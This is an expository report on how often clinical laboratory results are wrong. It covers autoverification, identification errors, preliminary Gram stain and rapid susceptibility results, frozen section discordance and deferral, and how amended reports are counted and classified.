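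Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software wrongly released a result, because specialists had not also judged every sample. In *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, however, Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić report that 80.66 percent of 246,579 results met the criteria for automatic release, and that experts objected to only 45 of those, or about one in 4,400. The experts would also have released 2,057 of the results that the rules held. The rules therefore made far more unnecessary holds, which are the safer error, than doubtful releases.

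Other laboratories check a sample. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that passed during a trial run and found no mistakes. With no errors in a random sample of 151, the true error rate could be as high as about 2 percent. The laboratory then put the rules into service, and 75.2 percent of 57,488 specimens passed.

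All these comparisons measure agreement with specialists, who can also be wrong. Çinpolat cites an earlier Turkish study in which agreement between seven reviewers and a set of rules ranged from minimal to moderate, so the figures depend partly on who does the reviewing. A specialist who sees only the numbers would also approve results from a swapped tube if the values were plausible. Detecting the swap requires other evidence, such as the label, the order or the patient.

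### How many wrong-patient errors get out?

In *Identification errors involving clinical laboratories* (2006), a CAP study, 120 laboratories spent five weeks recording cases in which they had released a result for the wrong patient or specimen, or in which someone had stepped in to prevent it. Staff caught 85 percent of the errors before release. The errors they missed came to 55 per million billable tests.

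The first figure is a share of errors, and the second is a rate per test. If the 55 errors per million tests are the same errors as the uncaught 15 percent, the laboratories' total rate, including the errors that were caught, was 55 ÷ 0.15, or about 367 identification errors per million tests. That is about one in 2,700.

The study's other numbers fit this reading. It recorded 345 adverse events, an average of one for every 18 errors. That implies about 6,200 errors, about 930 of them released. At 55 per million tests, that many would come from about 17 million tests, or 140,000 per laboratory over the five weeks. This is a plausible workload for a hospital and roughly half of what Çanakkale handles in a month.

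The figure of 367 includes only errors that somebody noticed. Ford (2005), in *Catching ID errors where it counts*, quotes Paul Valenstein, who led the study with Stephen Raab, as saying that nobody knows how often identification errors really occur. Mix-ups that no one notices have all escaped, so counting them would raise both the starting rate and the escape rate and bring the share caught below 85 percent. Ford also gives a slightly higher escape rate of 60 per million, from before the study's formal publication, which would put the starting rate at 400.

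A quarter of the laboratories caught at least 95 percent of their recorded errors before release, while another quarter caught less than 70 percent. Errors discovered after release ranged from fewer than 20 per million tests in the lowest quarter of laboratories to 130 or more in the highest. Because a high error count may only mean that staff look harder, Valenstein and Raab advise laboratories to track the percentage of errors they catch before release. But a laboratory that never looks for errors after release will appear to have caught nearly all of them.

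Valenstein argues for several different checks because each one misses some errors. A *check digit* is an extra digit that a computer calculates from the rest of a specimen number. It reveals typing mistakes, but it can't reveal that someone has put another patient's label on a tube, because the number and check digit on that label are correct for the other patient. Chemistry and haematology sections that regularly compared identification numbers with a database of existing patients caught a larger share of errors before release. Rejecting or investigating specimens whose labels didn't match the order showed no significant link with lower error rates, though Valenstein thought the study might have been too small to find one.

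Most of the adverse events inconvenienced patients without doing permanent harm. But at the study's rate, all US hospital laboratories together would have more than 160,000 adverse events a year. The count is two decades old, and laboratories have automated a good deal since then.

### Second checks on selected cases

Few laboratories have enough staff for a second person to check every result, so they choose which cases to check again. In surgical pathology, the final release of a report is called *sign-out*. *Surgical Pathology Case Reviews Before Sign-Out*, another CAP study, found that second pathologists at 45 laboratories examined 1,183 of 18,032 cases, or 6.6 percent, before sign-out.

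The two main reasons for the reviews were a difficult diagnosis, in 46.2 percent, and a departmental policy requiring an audit, in 43 percent. Review for difficulty depends on the first pathologist recognising that a case is hard, while a policy can also catch cases in which that pathologist is confident and wrong. Laboratories with a policy reviewed 9.6 percent of their cases, compared with 6.5 percent in those without one. Almost half of the reviewed cases involved cancer, where a wrong diagnosis can lead to needless surgery or a missed chance to treat. The study measured how widely laboratories use second review, but not how many errors the second pathologist found.

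Attaway, Smith and Rhoads (2024), in *Another way?*, measured the yield of a second check on blood cultures. Sometimes the incubator signals growth in a bottle but the person reading the Gram stain sees no organisms. Either the signal is a false alarm or the reader has missed something. The laboratory they describe then prepares another slide with the Wayson stain, which turns organisms deep blue so they stand out from the background.

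Over a year, 20,129 of the laboratory's blood cultures signalled positive. Excluding quality-control samples and similar cases, staff re-stained 551 in which they had seen no organisms.

| Outcome after re-staining | Cultures |
|---|---|
| Organisms visible on the second slide | 76 |
| Nothing visible, but an organism later grew on a plate | 61 |
| Nothing visible and nothing grew | 414 |
| Total | 551 |

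The second slide revealed organisms in 76 of the 137 cultures that contained them, and each find took about seven slides. It missed the other 61. (The paper's text once gives this number as 67, but its table and totals all support 61.) The missed cultures included 30 with yeasts and six with *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a second negative slide was far from proof that the bottle was clear. Staff therefore keep such bottles in the incubator and still culture them on plates. Finding the organism under the microscope instead of waiting for the plates can save about a day.

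It isn't clear how much the stain itself contributed. Many of the organisms it revealed were thin, faint bacteria that a Gram stain shows poorly. Others were round Gram-positive bacteria that readers normally see easily, and Attaway and colleagues suggest that a second look with any stain might have found those. The laboratory has no comparison group that got a repeat Gram stain instead.

The laboratory does not report the Wayson result to the ward. If the second slide is positive, staff go back to the original Gram stain, knowing there is something to find, and report what kind of organism it is, so doctors get a result in the form they are used to. Staff do this check whenever the machine and the reader disagree, even if the reader has no doubts. It adds little work because it applies to under 3 percent of positive cultures.

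### A rule that also binds the recipient

A status label lets the recipient decide how to use an early result, but US drug-testing rules for transport workers restrict that choice. The Department of Transportation's rules (49 CFR Part 40) cover employees in safety-sensitive jobs, such as bus and lorry drivers. When a laboratory confirms a positive test, it reports the result to a *medical review officer*, a doctor who considers whether there is a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription. Section 40.21 prohibits employers from temporarily removing an employee from safety-sensitive duties (known as standing the employee down) before the officer has finished verifying the result.

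The laboratory has already confirmed the positive at this stage, so the chemistry is usually sound. Only the officer's review can settle what the result means for this employee. The rule protects people from losing work or reputation over a medicine they were entitled to take. It also means that someone who did use an illegal drug may keep driving until the review is complete.

Employers who consider that risk too great can ask for a waiver. They must explain why standing employees down is necessary for safety, and supply two years of their own figures on how many positive, adulterated or substituted results the laboratory confirmed and how many of those the officer then verified. Employers therefore have to disclose how often the officer did not verify a result the laboratory had confirmed. DOT's agencies may grant the waiver only if they find a high probability that the proposed procedures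 will improve safety and protect employees' interests in fairness and confidentiality.

The conditions limit the damage if the laboratory result doesn't hold up:

- The employee keeps full pay and benefits, and stops only safety-sensitive work.
- The officer's review starts no later than the stand-down, which can last at most five days unless the officer says in writing that more time is needed.
- The employer treats everyone in the same job category alike and keeps the reason for the removal confidential.
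- If the officer verifies the test as negative or cancels it, the employee returns to work immediately, and the employer keeps no identifiable record of the laboratory's positive.

Even with a waiver, the officer may tell the employer only that a positive, adulterated or substituted result has arrived, without further details such as the name of the drug, under another section of the rules reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Drug and Alcohol Testing*. An employer who stands someone down without a waiver, or outside its terms, faces enforcement action.

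DOT can enforce this because it regulates the employer. A laboratory has no such power over a ward, and it would rarely want a doctor to wait for the final report before treating sepsis. The rule suits decisions where acting early can harm the person tested and the final result will arrive within days.

### Can patients see results awaiting confirmation?

Patients also receive results, and many can now read them online. US rules against *information blocking* limit when healthcare providers and software companies can interfere with access to electronic health information. ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology, explains in its *FAQ Topics* how the rules apply to unfinished results.

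It lists laboratory results awaiting confirmation as an example of data that may not be appropriate to disclose until they are final. But if someone uses the data to make decisions about a patient's care, the data become part of the record that the rules cover. A phoned Gram stain result that leads a doctor to change an antibiotic would appear to be covered, whatever its status code, while a half-finished test that nobody has acted on may not be.

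Providers don't have to send out results until a patient asks for them. ONC then expects a timely answer, and in practice the patient may be able to see a result at the same time as the doctor who ordered it. A hospital also can't hold every result for a few days to give clinicians time to judge whether it might cause harm. ONC concludes that such a general delay does not qualify for the exception for preventing harm, which covers only practices no broader than necessary to reduce a risk of harm.

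ISO's standard is somewhat at odds with this for the most serious findings. It advises laboratory managers to ensure that patients don't receive results with serious implications, such as those of some genetic tests, without an opportunity for counselling. A US hospital that wants to follow both has to identify those results individually or arrange the counselling before the test.

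## How often do preliminary results turn out wrong?

The risk of showing a doctor or patient a preliminary result depends partly on how often the final result contradicts it. In one large comparison, about one Gram stain in 85 disagreed with the final blood culture. In a study of a rapid drug-susceptibility test, more than one patient in four had a discrepancy. These figures measure different things, and a laboratory can lower such a rate without becoming more accurate.

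### Gram stains of blood cultures

Schifman and colleagues, who timed the reporting of Gram stains at 64 laboratories for CAP, also checked their accuracy. Each laboratory compared up to 100 preliminary results with the final cultures. Of 5,021 results, 59 (1.2 percent) disagreed with the culture. Disagreements were much more common for Gram-positive bacilli, which are rod-shaped bacteria that stain purple, and for mixed cultures, which contain more than one organism.

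| Class | Results | Discordant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-positive bacilli | 335 | 20 | 6.0% |
| Mixed cultures | 106 | 22 | 20.8% |
| Everything else | 4,580 | 17 | 0.4% |
| All | 5,021 | 59 | 1.2% |

If no culture belongs to both classes, the first two rows account for about 9 percent of the results and 71 percent of the disagreements. Among the remaining results, the stain was wrong about once in 270.

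Inexperienced readers don't seem to be the cause. According to CAP Today, the study found no difference in accuracy between specialist microbiologists and other staff. Frederick Meier, one of its authors, told the magazine that most of the discordances were mixed cultures. In the published counts, mixed cultures made up 22 of the 59 discordances, the largest class but not a majority.

Bacteria can themselves make a Gram stain hard to read. Maryani, Sari and colleagues studied misread stains at an Indonesian hospital in *Kesalahan Interpretasi Gram sebagai Laporan Pendahuluan pada Kultur Darah Positif*. They explain that *Bacillus*, a Gram-positive rod, stains differently as it ages. Early in growth, at least 95 percent of it stains purple. Late in growth, 40 to 50 percent stains pink, rising to 90 to 95 percent once growth has stopped. So they advise staining a bottle as soon as it signals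 growth. The stain from a bottle that signals in the evening but waits until morning may be easier to misread.

In mixed cultures, one organism often outgrows the other, and the scarcer one may not appear on the slide at all. Maryani and colleagues suggest making two or three slides from each bottle to improve the odds of seeing it.

### Could a laboratory hold back the risky results?

If 9 percent of results contain 71 percent of the errors, a laboratory might hold that 9 percent for a second look and release the rest at once. This staging gate works only if staff know which class a result belongs to before they release it. Often they learn that a culture is mixed only when a second organism grows on the plate a day later. If the slide shows only one kind of bacterium, the reader reports one kind and has no reason to hold the result.

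The CAP figures therefore support this gate only if the laboratories sorted cultures by what the slide showed. If they sorted them by what eventually grew, the 20.8 percent figure applies to a group that nobody could have identified when the slide was read.

The Indonesian study is small, but it lists each error, so readers can see what the gate would have done. In April 2011, staff misread six of 135 positive cultures, or 4.4 percent.

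| Stain result | What grew | Held by a gate for Gram-positive bacilli and mixed stains? |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-positive cocci (two cultures) | *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which is Gram-negative | No |
| Gram-positive bacilli | *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which is Gram-negative | Yes |
| Gram-negative bacilli | *Bacillus*, which is Gram-positive | No |
| Gram-negative bacilli | *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Enterobacter aerogenes* | No |
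| Gram-negative bacilli | *Escherichia coli* and *Acinetobacter* | No |

The gate would have caught one of the six errors. Only the final culture showed that three others, the *Bacillus* and the two mixed cultures, belonged to the risky classes. With so few errors, the true error rate at this hospital could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 percent. Whether the last row counts as an error is also arguable, because both organisms are Gram-negative and the stain had correctly shown that.

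A gate can work when the early result itself contains the warning sign. In the laboratory that Attaway and colleagues studied, a result of "no organisms seen" prompts a second stain, which raised the share of organisms that staff could see under the microscope from 99.32 to 99.71 percent.

Preliminary findings of fungus can also be wrong. *Defining the value of medical microbiology consultation* describes a laboratory scientist who saw what looked like fungus in a positive blood culture and phoned the doctor. The doctor replied that another hospital had found Gram-negative rods in the same patient. A second look at the slide showed unusually long rods, which a rapid test identified as *Salmonella*, and the patient avoided a possible course of antifungal drugs. The laboratory's director then introduced criteria for consulting a colleague whenever staff suspect fungus in a stain from a normally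 sterile part of the body. Staff can apply this rule immediately because their own suspicion triggers it. In the original case, however, the error came to light only because the doctor knew about the other hospital's result, which the laboratory didn't have.

### Stains of other specimens

Blood culture is an easy case for the Gram stain because the bacteria have multiplied in broth before staining. Staff stain most other specimens, such as pus, without growing the bacteria first. *Multicenter Assessment of Gram Stain Error Rates* (Samuel, Balada-Llasat and colleagues, 2016) compared stain and culture results for 6,115 non-blood specimens at four large US hospitals and found disagreement in 5 percent.

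In 58 percent of the disagreements, the stain showed no organisms, but the culture grew a significant amount of bacteria. In the other 42 percent, the reader reported organisms that never grew. Neither pattern proves that the reader made a mistake, because bacteria too sparse to see can still grow, and antibiotics can kill bacteria that remain visible on the slide. When Samuel and colleagues reviewed the 263 slides still available, they attributed 63 discrepancies (24 percent) to the reader. That share ranged from 9 percent at one hospital to 45 percent at another.

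The discordance rate also depends on how doctors collect the specimen. *A pilot study to compare swab versus fluid culture* sampled 71 infected sites twice, once with a swab and once by taking fluid or tissue. Stain and culture showed the same main organisms in 74.6 percent of the fluid and tissue samples but in only 54.9 percent of the swabs. A hospital that relies on swabs could therefore have a much higher discordance rate than one that collects fluid or tissue, even if their staff read stains equally well.

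### Rapid susceptibility tests

More can go wrong when a laboratory reports which drugs will work, because each report contains many results. *Implementation of a Rapid Phenotypic Susceptibility Platform for Gram-Negative Bloodstream Infections* (Robinson, Stilwell and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine that names the organism and tests drugs against it within seven hours of a positive signal. The University of Virginia's hospital ran it alongside the standard method for a year, in 250 patients. Specialists in the hospital's antimicrobial stewardship programme saw the rapid results first, decided which ones the laboratory should release, and phoned the treating doctors with advice.

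The two methods disagreed in 69 of the 250 episodes (28 percent). The table shows what happened to these patients' treatment.

| Discrepancy | Episodes | Stayed on needlessly broad drugs | Moved to needlessly broad drugs | Moved to an inactive drug | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identification | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Identification but no drug results | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong organism | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
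| Missed a second organism | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Preferred drug wrongly ruled out | 23 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Narrower drug wrongly called effective | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 69 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 31 |

The machine returned no result in the 22 reports in the first two rows, so none of those reports was false. Excluding them leaves 47 episodes (19 percent) in which the standard method contradicted the machine's result or showed it to be incomplete.

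The specialists gave wrong advice in ten of the 69 episodes, or 4 percent of all patients. Five of their 25 recommendations to broaden treatment were unnecessary, and five of their 82 recommendations to narrow it switched patients to a drug that did not work. Two of those five patients had a mixed infection. The machine correctly identified only two of the eight mixed cultures whose organisms it was designed to recognise. Four patients with discrepant results died in hospital, but none of them had been switched to an inactive drug.

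With the rapid test, patients received the preferred drug a median of 21 hours sooner. The test did not measurably improve survival or shorten hospital stays, and a hospital panel voted to stop using it because the benefit did not justify an uncommon but potentially serious risk. A later randomised trial of 850 patients, summarised in epocrates' *Rapid susceptibility testing falls short on outcomes in gram negative bacteremia* (2026), also found that rapid susceptibility testing did not improve outcomes.

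Another hospital, Tufts Medical Center in Boston, kept the same machine but changed which results it reported. Freeman Weiss, Zelenkov and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into discrepancies, a single-center experience with Accelerate Pheno for gram-negative bacteremia*, found 147 discrepancies in 96 patients there. Nearly nine in ten overstated resistance, which is the safer kind of error. Results for the antibiotic ceftazidime were especially poor, matching the standard method's category only 79.5 percent of the time. Doctors who saw false resistance to it suspected an enzyme that defeats many related drugs, so they kept patients on broader treatment. The hospital rarely chose ceftazidime as a first treatment, so the laboratory dropped it from its rapid reports with little loss.

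Staff can apply a rule based on the drug at release because they always know which drug a result concerns, but they usually can't apply a rule for mixed cultures then. They can also use a rule based on the species once the machine has identified it. In Virginia, 20 of 35 results for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with one major family of antibiotics falsely showed resistance. Tufts also told technicians to withhold and repeat contradictory results, such as resistance to a powerful drug alongside susceptibility to a weaker related drug. Technicians often noticed the contradiction only after the report had gone out, and Freeman Weiss and colleagues would prefer that software apply the rule.

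None of these rules would have stopped the error in one mixed infection. The machine reported *Proteus mirabilis*, susceptible to the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The report was plausible and apparently correct for that organism, and the patient's doctors narrowed the treatment. The plates later also grew *E. coli*, which was resistant to ceftriaxone.

### Discordance and deferral in frozen sections

A test can look more accurate if it gives fewer results. *Clinical evaluation of EUCAST rapid antimicrobial susceptibility testing* reports 99.4 percent agreement with routine testing after six hours, but only 70 percent of results were interpretable by then, and doctors had to wait for the rest. The agreement figure is a good reason to trust the results available at six hours, but it doesn't measure how often a result will be available.

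During an operation, pathologists must also choose between giving a preliminary diagnosis and deferring it. In a review of 3,675 frozen section diagnoses over three years, 96 disagreed with the final diagnosis (2.7 percent) and pathologists deferred 114 (3.1 percent). The 2.7 percent figure appears to exclude the deferred cases, since 96 is 2.6 percent of 3,675. Published discordance rates range from 1.4 to 12.9 percent, with a median of 2.9 percent.

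Suppose a pathologist reads 1,000 frozen sections and would be wrong on 1 percent of the 900 straightforward cases and 30 percent of the 100 difficult ones. Answering every case would produce 9 + 30 = 39 errors, a discordance rate of 3.9 percent. Deferring all the difficult cases would leave nine errors in 900 answers, a rate of 1 percent. Deferring lowers the rate without making the pathologist any better at reading slides, and it withholds 70 correct answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. Whether deferring is better depends on what the surgeon would have done with each answer.

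The next table shows both rates. Its second row comes from a review that Mathias (2016) summarised for surgical managers in *Discrepancies between intraop frozen section and final pathology reports*, and the two rows below it are parts of the same review. The ovarian series comes from *Accuracy of intraoperative frozen section in the diagnosis of ovarian neoplasms*, and the largest series comes from *Five-year review of intraoperative pathology consultation in a single institution* (2021).

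| Cases | Discordant | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 3,675 diagnoses over three years | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1,042 frozen sections over six months | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| – 158 gynaecological | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| – 97 gastrointestinal | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 217 ovarian tumours | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 19,145 consultations over five years | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Surgeons failed to get a correct answer during the operation in 13.4 percent of gastrointestinal cases and 10.1 percent of gynaecological cases at the same hospital, even though discordance was higher in the gynaecological cases. This was because pathologists deferred many more of the gastrointestinal cases. Breast specimens in the first review show a similar pattern, with some of the lowest discordance and highest deferral rates of any organ.

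The largest series has the lowest rates of both deferral and discordance, so frequent deferral does not explain its low discordance. Its pathologists may have had easier cases or a more generous definition of agreement.

Leaving out deferred cases can also raise an accuracy figure. In the ovarian series, the frozen section matched the final diagnosis in 198 of 217 patients, or 91.2 percent. Excluding the seven deferred cases, as the later analysis did, raises this to 198 of 210, or 94.3 percent.

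It isn't always clear what counts as a deferral. If a pathologist reports a growth in the muscle of the womb as a "spindle cell neoplasm", the report describes the shape of the cells but leaves open whether the tumour is malignant. That may be an honest way to defer. But if the slide plainly shows dead tissue and many dividing cells, a stricter reviewer would count the same report as a missed cancer.

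Accuracy also varies with the kind of tumour. *Ovarian intraoperative consultation* (Felicelli, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 657 ovarian cases and found that pathologists using frozen sections classed 94.2 percent correctly. They recognised 98.7 percent of the tumours that proved benign, 88.5 percent of those that proved borderline (between benign and malignant) and 87.1 percent of those that proved malignant. Despite the high overall accuracy, they missed about one malignant tumour in eight.

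A surgeon can't apply these three percentages directly, because they start from the final diagnosis, which isn't available during the operation. The surgeon needs to know how often a tumour called benign at that point turns out to be malignant, which also depends on how common malignant tumours are among the hospital's patients.

### Sampling errors and interpretation errors

An *interpretation error* occurs when the diagnostic tissue is on the slide and the pathologist misreads it. A *sampling error* occurs when that tissue never reaches the slide. The surgeon may have sent the wrong piece, or staff may have frozen the wrong part of it or not cut deeply enough into the frozen block.

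A second pathologist looking at the same slide can correct an error of interpretation but not the other kind. How much a second reading could help therefore depends on the share of discordances that come from interpretation, which varies widely. It was 27 percent in the review of 3,675 diagnoses, 42 percent in the five-year series and 17 of 24 in a Canadian series.

Albright, Isaacson and Robinson (2026), in *Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section*, traced each major error to the step where it arose. In 71 of 1,844 head and neck cases at the University of Iowa, the frozen-section diagnosis differed from the final diagnosis, and in 48 of those the correct answer would have changed the operation. Errors in interpretation caused 23 of the 48. In 14, staff had chosen the wrong tissue to freeze, and in nine they had not cut far enough into the block.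 Processing or communication problems caused the other two.

In one of the nine, the frozen slide held two pieces of tissue and the pathologist reported no cancer. The permanent slide, cut from deeper in the same block, held three pieces and showed at least an early, non-invasive carcinoma. Albright and colleagues recommend comparing the tissue visible in the block with the tissue on the slide, which could have caught the missing piece at the time and requires no expertise in cancer.

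Pathologists would generally rather cut through the whole block during the operation than save some tissue for later, because finding a cancer the next day is too late to guide the surgeon. This can make frozen sections look more accurate than they are. A very small metastasis in a lymph node could be lost between slices, and with no tissue left for the final examination, the laboratory would record the frozen section as correct.

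Dehan, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Major Frozen Section Interpretation Error*, looked for conditions under which pathologists misread slides. Of 6,910 results, 199 were discordant. Interpretation errors accounted for 72 of these, and 34 of the 72 were major. Pathologists working outside their own specialty made 82.4 percent of the major errors, and those with less than ten years' experience made 55.9 percent. In 47.1 percent of the major errors, the pathologist had no earlier material from the patient for comparison.

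A department knows all of this before anyone reads the slide, so it could require a second reader in such cases. But these percentages are shares of the 34 errors (82.4 percent is 28 of them), so a large share does not necessarily mean a high risk. If pathologists working outside their specialty also read 82 percent of all slides, they would be no more error-prone than their colleagues. To choose which cases to hold, the department also needs the number of slides in each group.

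### From disagreement to harm

Pathologists usually call a discrepancy major if it could have changed treatment. Zaiem, Deirawan and colleagues, in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Frozen Section Diagnosis in Ovarian Tumors*, also checked what happened to the patients. Of 618 frozen sections, 76 had minor discrepancies and 33 had major ones. Only three of the 33 had clinical consequences: one patient underwent an unnecessary procedure, and doctors advised two others to have a second operation. No patient with a major discrepancy died within 30 days.

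Overall, 17.6 percent of the diagnoses changed in some way, 5.3 percent changed in a way that could have mattered, and about 0.5 percent led to a known consequence. The chart review may have missed some consequences. A hospital that reported only the first figure would exaggerate the risk of frozen sections, and if it reported only the last, it would overlook most of the cases it could learn from.

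The susceptibility studies differ even more on how often prescribing was affected. Robinson and colleagues found an effect in 55 percent of discrepant episodes, whereas Freeman Weiss and colleagues found one in only 8 of 89 patients (9 percent). Robinson's team had defined the preferred drug for each infection in advance, so they could identify patients who stayed on a drug that was too broad. These cases made up most of the effects they counted.

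A discrepancy can also affect later patients by making doctors trust early results less. Some infectious disease physicians at Tufts wrote in patients' charts that they preferred to "wait for final susceptibilities". By waiting, they lost the benefit of the early results, the great majority of which were right.

### Why these rates can't be ranked

The simplest obstacle to giving a single error rate is that the rate depends on the denominator. In Virginia, the rapid test misclassified a resistant organism as susceptible eight times. Those errors made up 0.3 percent of all 2,375 drug results, but 4 percent of the results in which the organism was resistant. About 7 percent of drug results contained some error, yet 28 percent of patients had a discrepancy, partly because each patient had many results and partly because the patient figure includes missing answers.

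All these studies also judge the early result against a final one that can itself be wrong. Freeman Weiss and colleagues used a third method to retest 16 of the more serious disagreements between the rapid test and the standard method. It agreed with the standard method in ten and the rapid test in four, and gave an intermediate result in two. *Evaluation of Gram Stain Error Rates of Clinical Specimens* (Sajjad, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) reports 29 stains that disagreed with the culture. In four of them, the first culture had missed bacteria that can't grow in air, so the stains were right but still counted toward the 9.7 percent error rate. Frozen sections have the same problem. When specialist and general pathologists reread Zaiem's discrepant ovarian cases, they agreed only slightly with one another and with the final diagnosis.

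Two readings of the same sample sometimes differ even when neither is preliminary. *Internal quality assurance in diagnostic microbiology* describes a study in which staff secretly sent samples through the same laboratory twice. In 32 of 81 pairs of Gram stains, the two readings differed in at least one major way, usually over the quantity of blood cells or bacteria. Major errors occurred in 6.4 percent of individual items. A study that counted every such difference as discordance would report a far higher rate than one that counted only disagreements over whether the bacteria were purple or pink.

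A laboratory can avoid many of these problems by comparing its current results with its past ones, using the same definitions each time. Laboratories that took part in CAP's long-running monitoring of frozen sections brought discordance below 1 percent over five years. They would need to have tracked deferrals over those years to know whether their pathologists had become more accurate or just more cautious.

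## How often are final reports amended, and what do the counts miss?

Final results can still be wrong, and laboratories amend some reports after release. In surgical pathology, published amendment rates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, according to CAP committee members in CAP TODAY (2022). Much of this range comes from differences in what laboratories count and how hard they look for mistakes, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean poor work.

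The lowest rate in the table below is based on corrections at a Chinese university hospital in 2012, which Westgard discusses in a blog post, *Pre-analytical error rates at a Chinese hospital*. Two of the other rates come from CAP surveys of surgical pathology. *Amended Reports in Surgical Pathology and Implications for Diagnostic Error-Detection and Avoidance* (Nakhleh and Zarbo, 1998) covered 359 laboratories, and *Surgical pathology report defects* (Volmar, Idowu and colleagues, 2014) covered 73 institutions. *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (Lin) counted mistakes of every kind at a US core laboratory between January 2022 and May 2023. *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia* (Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick, 2025) gives 2024 figures from a programme that compares incident rates among mostly Australian laboratories.

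| Source | What they counted | Number | Out of | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westgard | Corrected reports | 126 | Over 1.1 million reports | 0.11 |
| Jayanetti and colleagues | Amended reports with significant patient impact | – | Episodes | 0.48 (80th percentile) |
| Nakhleh and Zarbo | Amended reports of four kinds | 3,147 | 1,667,547 cases | 1.9 |
| Lin | Errors at any stage of testing | 87,317 | 37,680,242 billable results | 2.3 |
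| Volmar and colleagues | Defects that led to a changed report | 1,688 | 360,218 cases | 4.7 |

The Australasian figure, originally 47.7 per 100,000, is a cut-off, not an average. About four-fifths of the rates that laboratories submitted were below it, so a typical laboratory's rate is lower, perhaps much lower.

The highest rate in the table is about 40 times the lowest. No two rows count the same thing, so we can't conclude that the Chinese hospital was 40 times more accurate than American pathologists.

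### Results, reports, cases and episodes

If a nurse puts the wrong name on one tube and the laboratory runs ten tests on it, the laboratory could count ten wrong results, one wrong specimen or one wrong report. The errors in Lin's study affected 0.23 percent of results but about 0.79 percent of specimens, because each specimen produced between three and four results on average. An episode in the Australasian programme is usually one request and may include several samples that arrive in the same bag. The report on a surgical pathology case may give a diagnosis, a grade, a body site and the state of the tissue's edges, and a mistake in any of them can lead to an amendment.

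Even laboratories that answer the same question may use different units. In 1996, the Washington State health department and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked small and large laboratories in the Pacific Northwest to track corrected reports for eight weeks. The 110 laboratories that gave usable answers reported 1,804 corrections to tests done on site. In *Corrected Patient Reports*, LaBeau, Simon and Steindel (1997) warn that some laboratories probably counted every test separately, while others counted a panel of tests as one or estimated the total.

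The average correction rate in that survey was 0.44 percent of tests, but the median was 0.07 percent. One laboratory in a doctor's office, which ran fewer than 100 tests, had a rate of 17.85 percent. Leaving it out lowers the average to about 0.28 percent. Very small laboratories can't produce a meaningful rate in eight weeks, because if a laboratory runs 50 tests, correcting a single report raises its rate from zero to 2 percent.

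A mislabelled unit can also change a figure greatly. Westgard lists causes for most of the Chinese hospital's corrections, including 63 corrected test values, 22 missed notifications of critical values and seven missed tests. The post labels these figures as frequencies per 10,000, but they are probably plain counts. A rate of 63 per 10,000 would mean nearly 7,000 corrected test values, and the hospital corrected only 126 reports in total.

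### Which changes count?

The later CAP survey found an amendment rate about two and a half times that of the earlier one, but its broader definition could account for nearly all of the apparent increase between 1996 and 2011. In the earlier survey, Nakhleh and Zarbo counted changes to a patient's identity, a final diagnosis, a preliminary written diagnosis, or other information that mattered for treatment or prognosis. In the later one, Volmar and colleagues counted every change that repaired a defect, and 58.4 percent of these were "other report defects", which can include misspellings and wrong dates. Without that group, their rate would be about 1.95 per 1,000, almost the same as the earlier 1.9. The remaining categories don't match exactly, so this doesn't prove that report quality stayed the same.

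Lin's count is broader still, because it includes errors that never reached a report. It combines technologists' interventions during testing, incident reports from hospital staff and automated searches of the laboratory system. Haemolysis (burst red cells) accounts for 69.6 percent of the errors. Excluding it leaves 26,569 errors, about 0.7 per 1,000 results. Only 972 of all the errors arose after the analysis. The Chinese count, by contrast, leaves out any error that staff caught before release, as Westgard points out.

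Laboratories may also call a changed report something other than "amended". Meier, Zarbo and colleagues (2008), in *Amended Reports*, found that pathologists at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit had been using six undefined terms for changed reports: addendum, addition, amendment, correction, revision and supplement. A count of reports labelled "corrected" would have missed an "addendum" that changed "benign prostate tissue" to prostate cancer. It would also have missed an "addition" that replaced a diagnosis because the laboratory had mixed up two patients' skin biopsies, and a "revision" that changed a mild cervical abnormality to a severe one after a gynaecologist phoned to question the report.

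The hospital then kept only two terms, *addendum* for a change that only adds information and *amendment* for any other change after release. This definition of "amendment" is narrower than HL7's general meaning of "amended", which also covers additions. LaBeau and colleagues note that some laboratory software labels a report "corrected" whenever someone adds to it, even if the original was right. Some laboratories in their survey also left out mistakes by ward nurses and clerks because they did not regard those errors as their own.

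### A classification of amendments

Meier and colleagues sorted amendments by what had gone wrong. They drafted categories from 141 amended reports, applied them to about 130 more and rewrote the definitions wherever reviewers disagreed or could not place a case. Four reviewers then independently classified another 430. The table shows the 225 amendments of 2004 by category and who discovered the defects. The remaining defects were found by someone else or by a person the team could not identify.

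| Category | Examples | Amendments | Found by pathologists | Found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Benign tissue called malignant, a missed tumour, a wrong grade | 53 | 39 | 5 |
| Misidentification | Wrong patient, organ, side of the body or location | 44 | 6 | 29 |
| Specimen defect | A lost or unrepresentative sample, or a missing extra test | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Report defect | A typing error, a wrong doctor's name, a transmission fault | 108 | 47 | 33 |

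A misinterpretation can be an overcall, which adds a finding that isn't there, an undercall, which misses one that is, or a misclassification, which confuses two similar diagnoses without affecting treatment. An error is *primary* if it switches the result between positive and negative or between benign and malignant, and *secondary* if it concerns features such as the grade or stage of a known cancer.

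To test the categories, the team measured agreement between reviewers with a statistic called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

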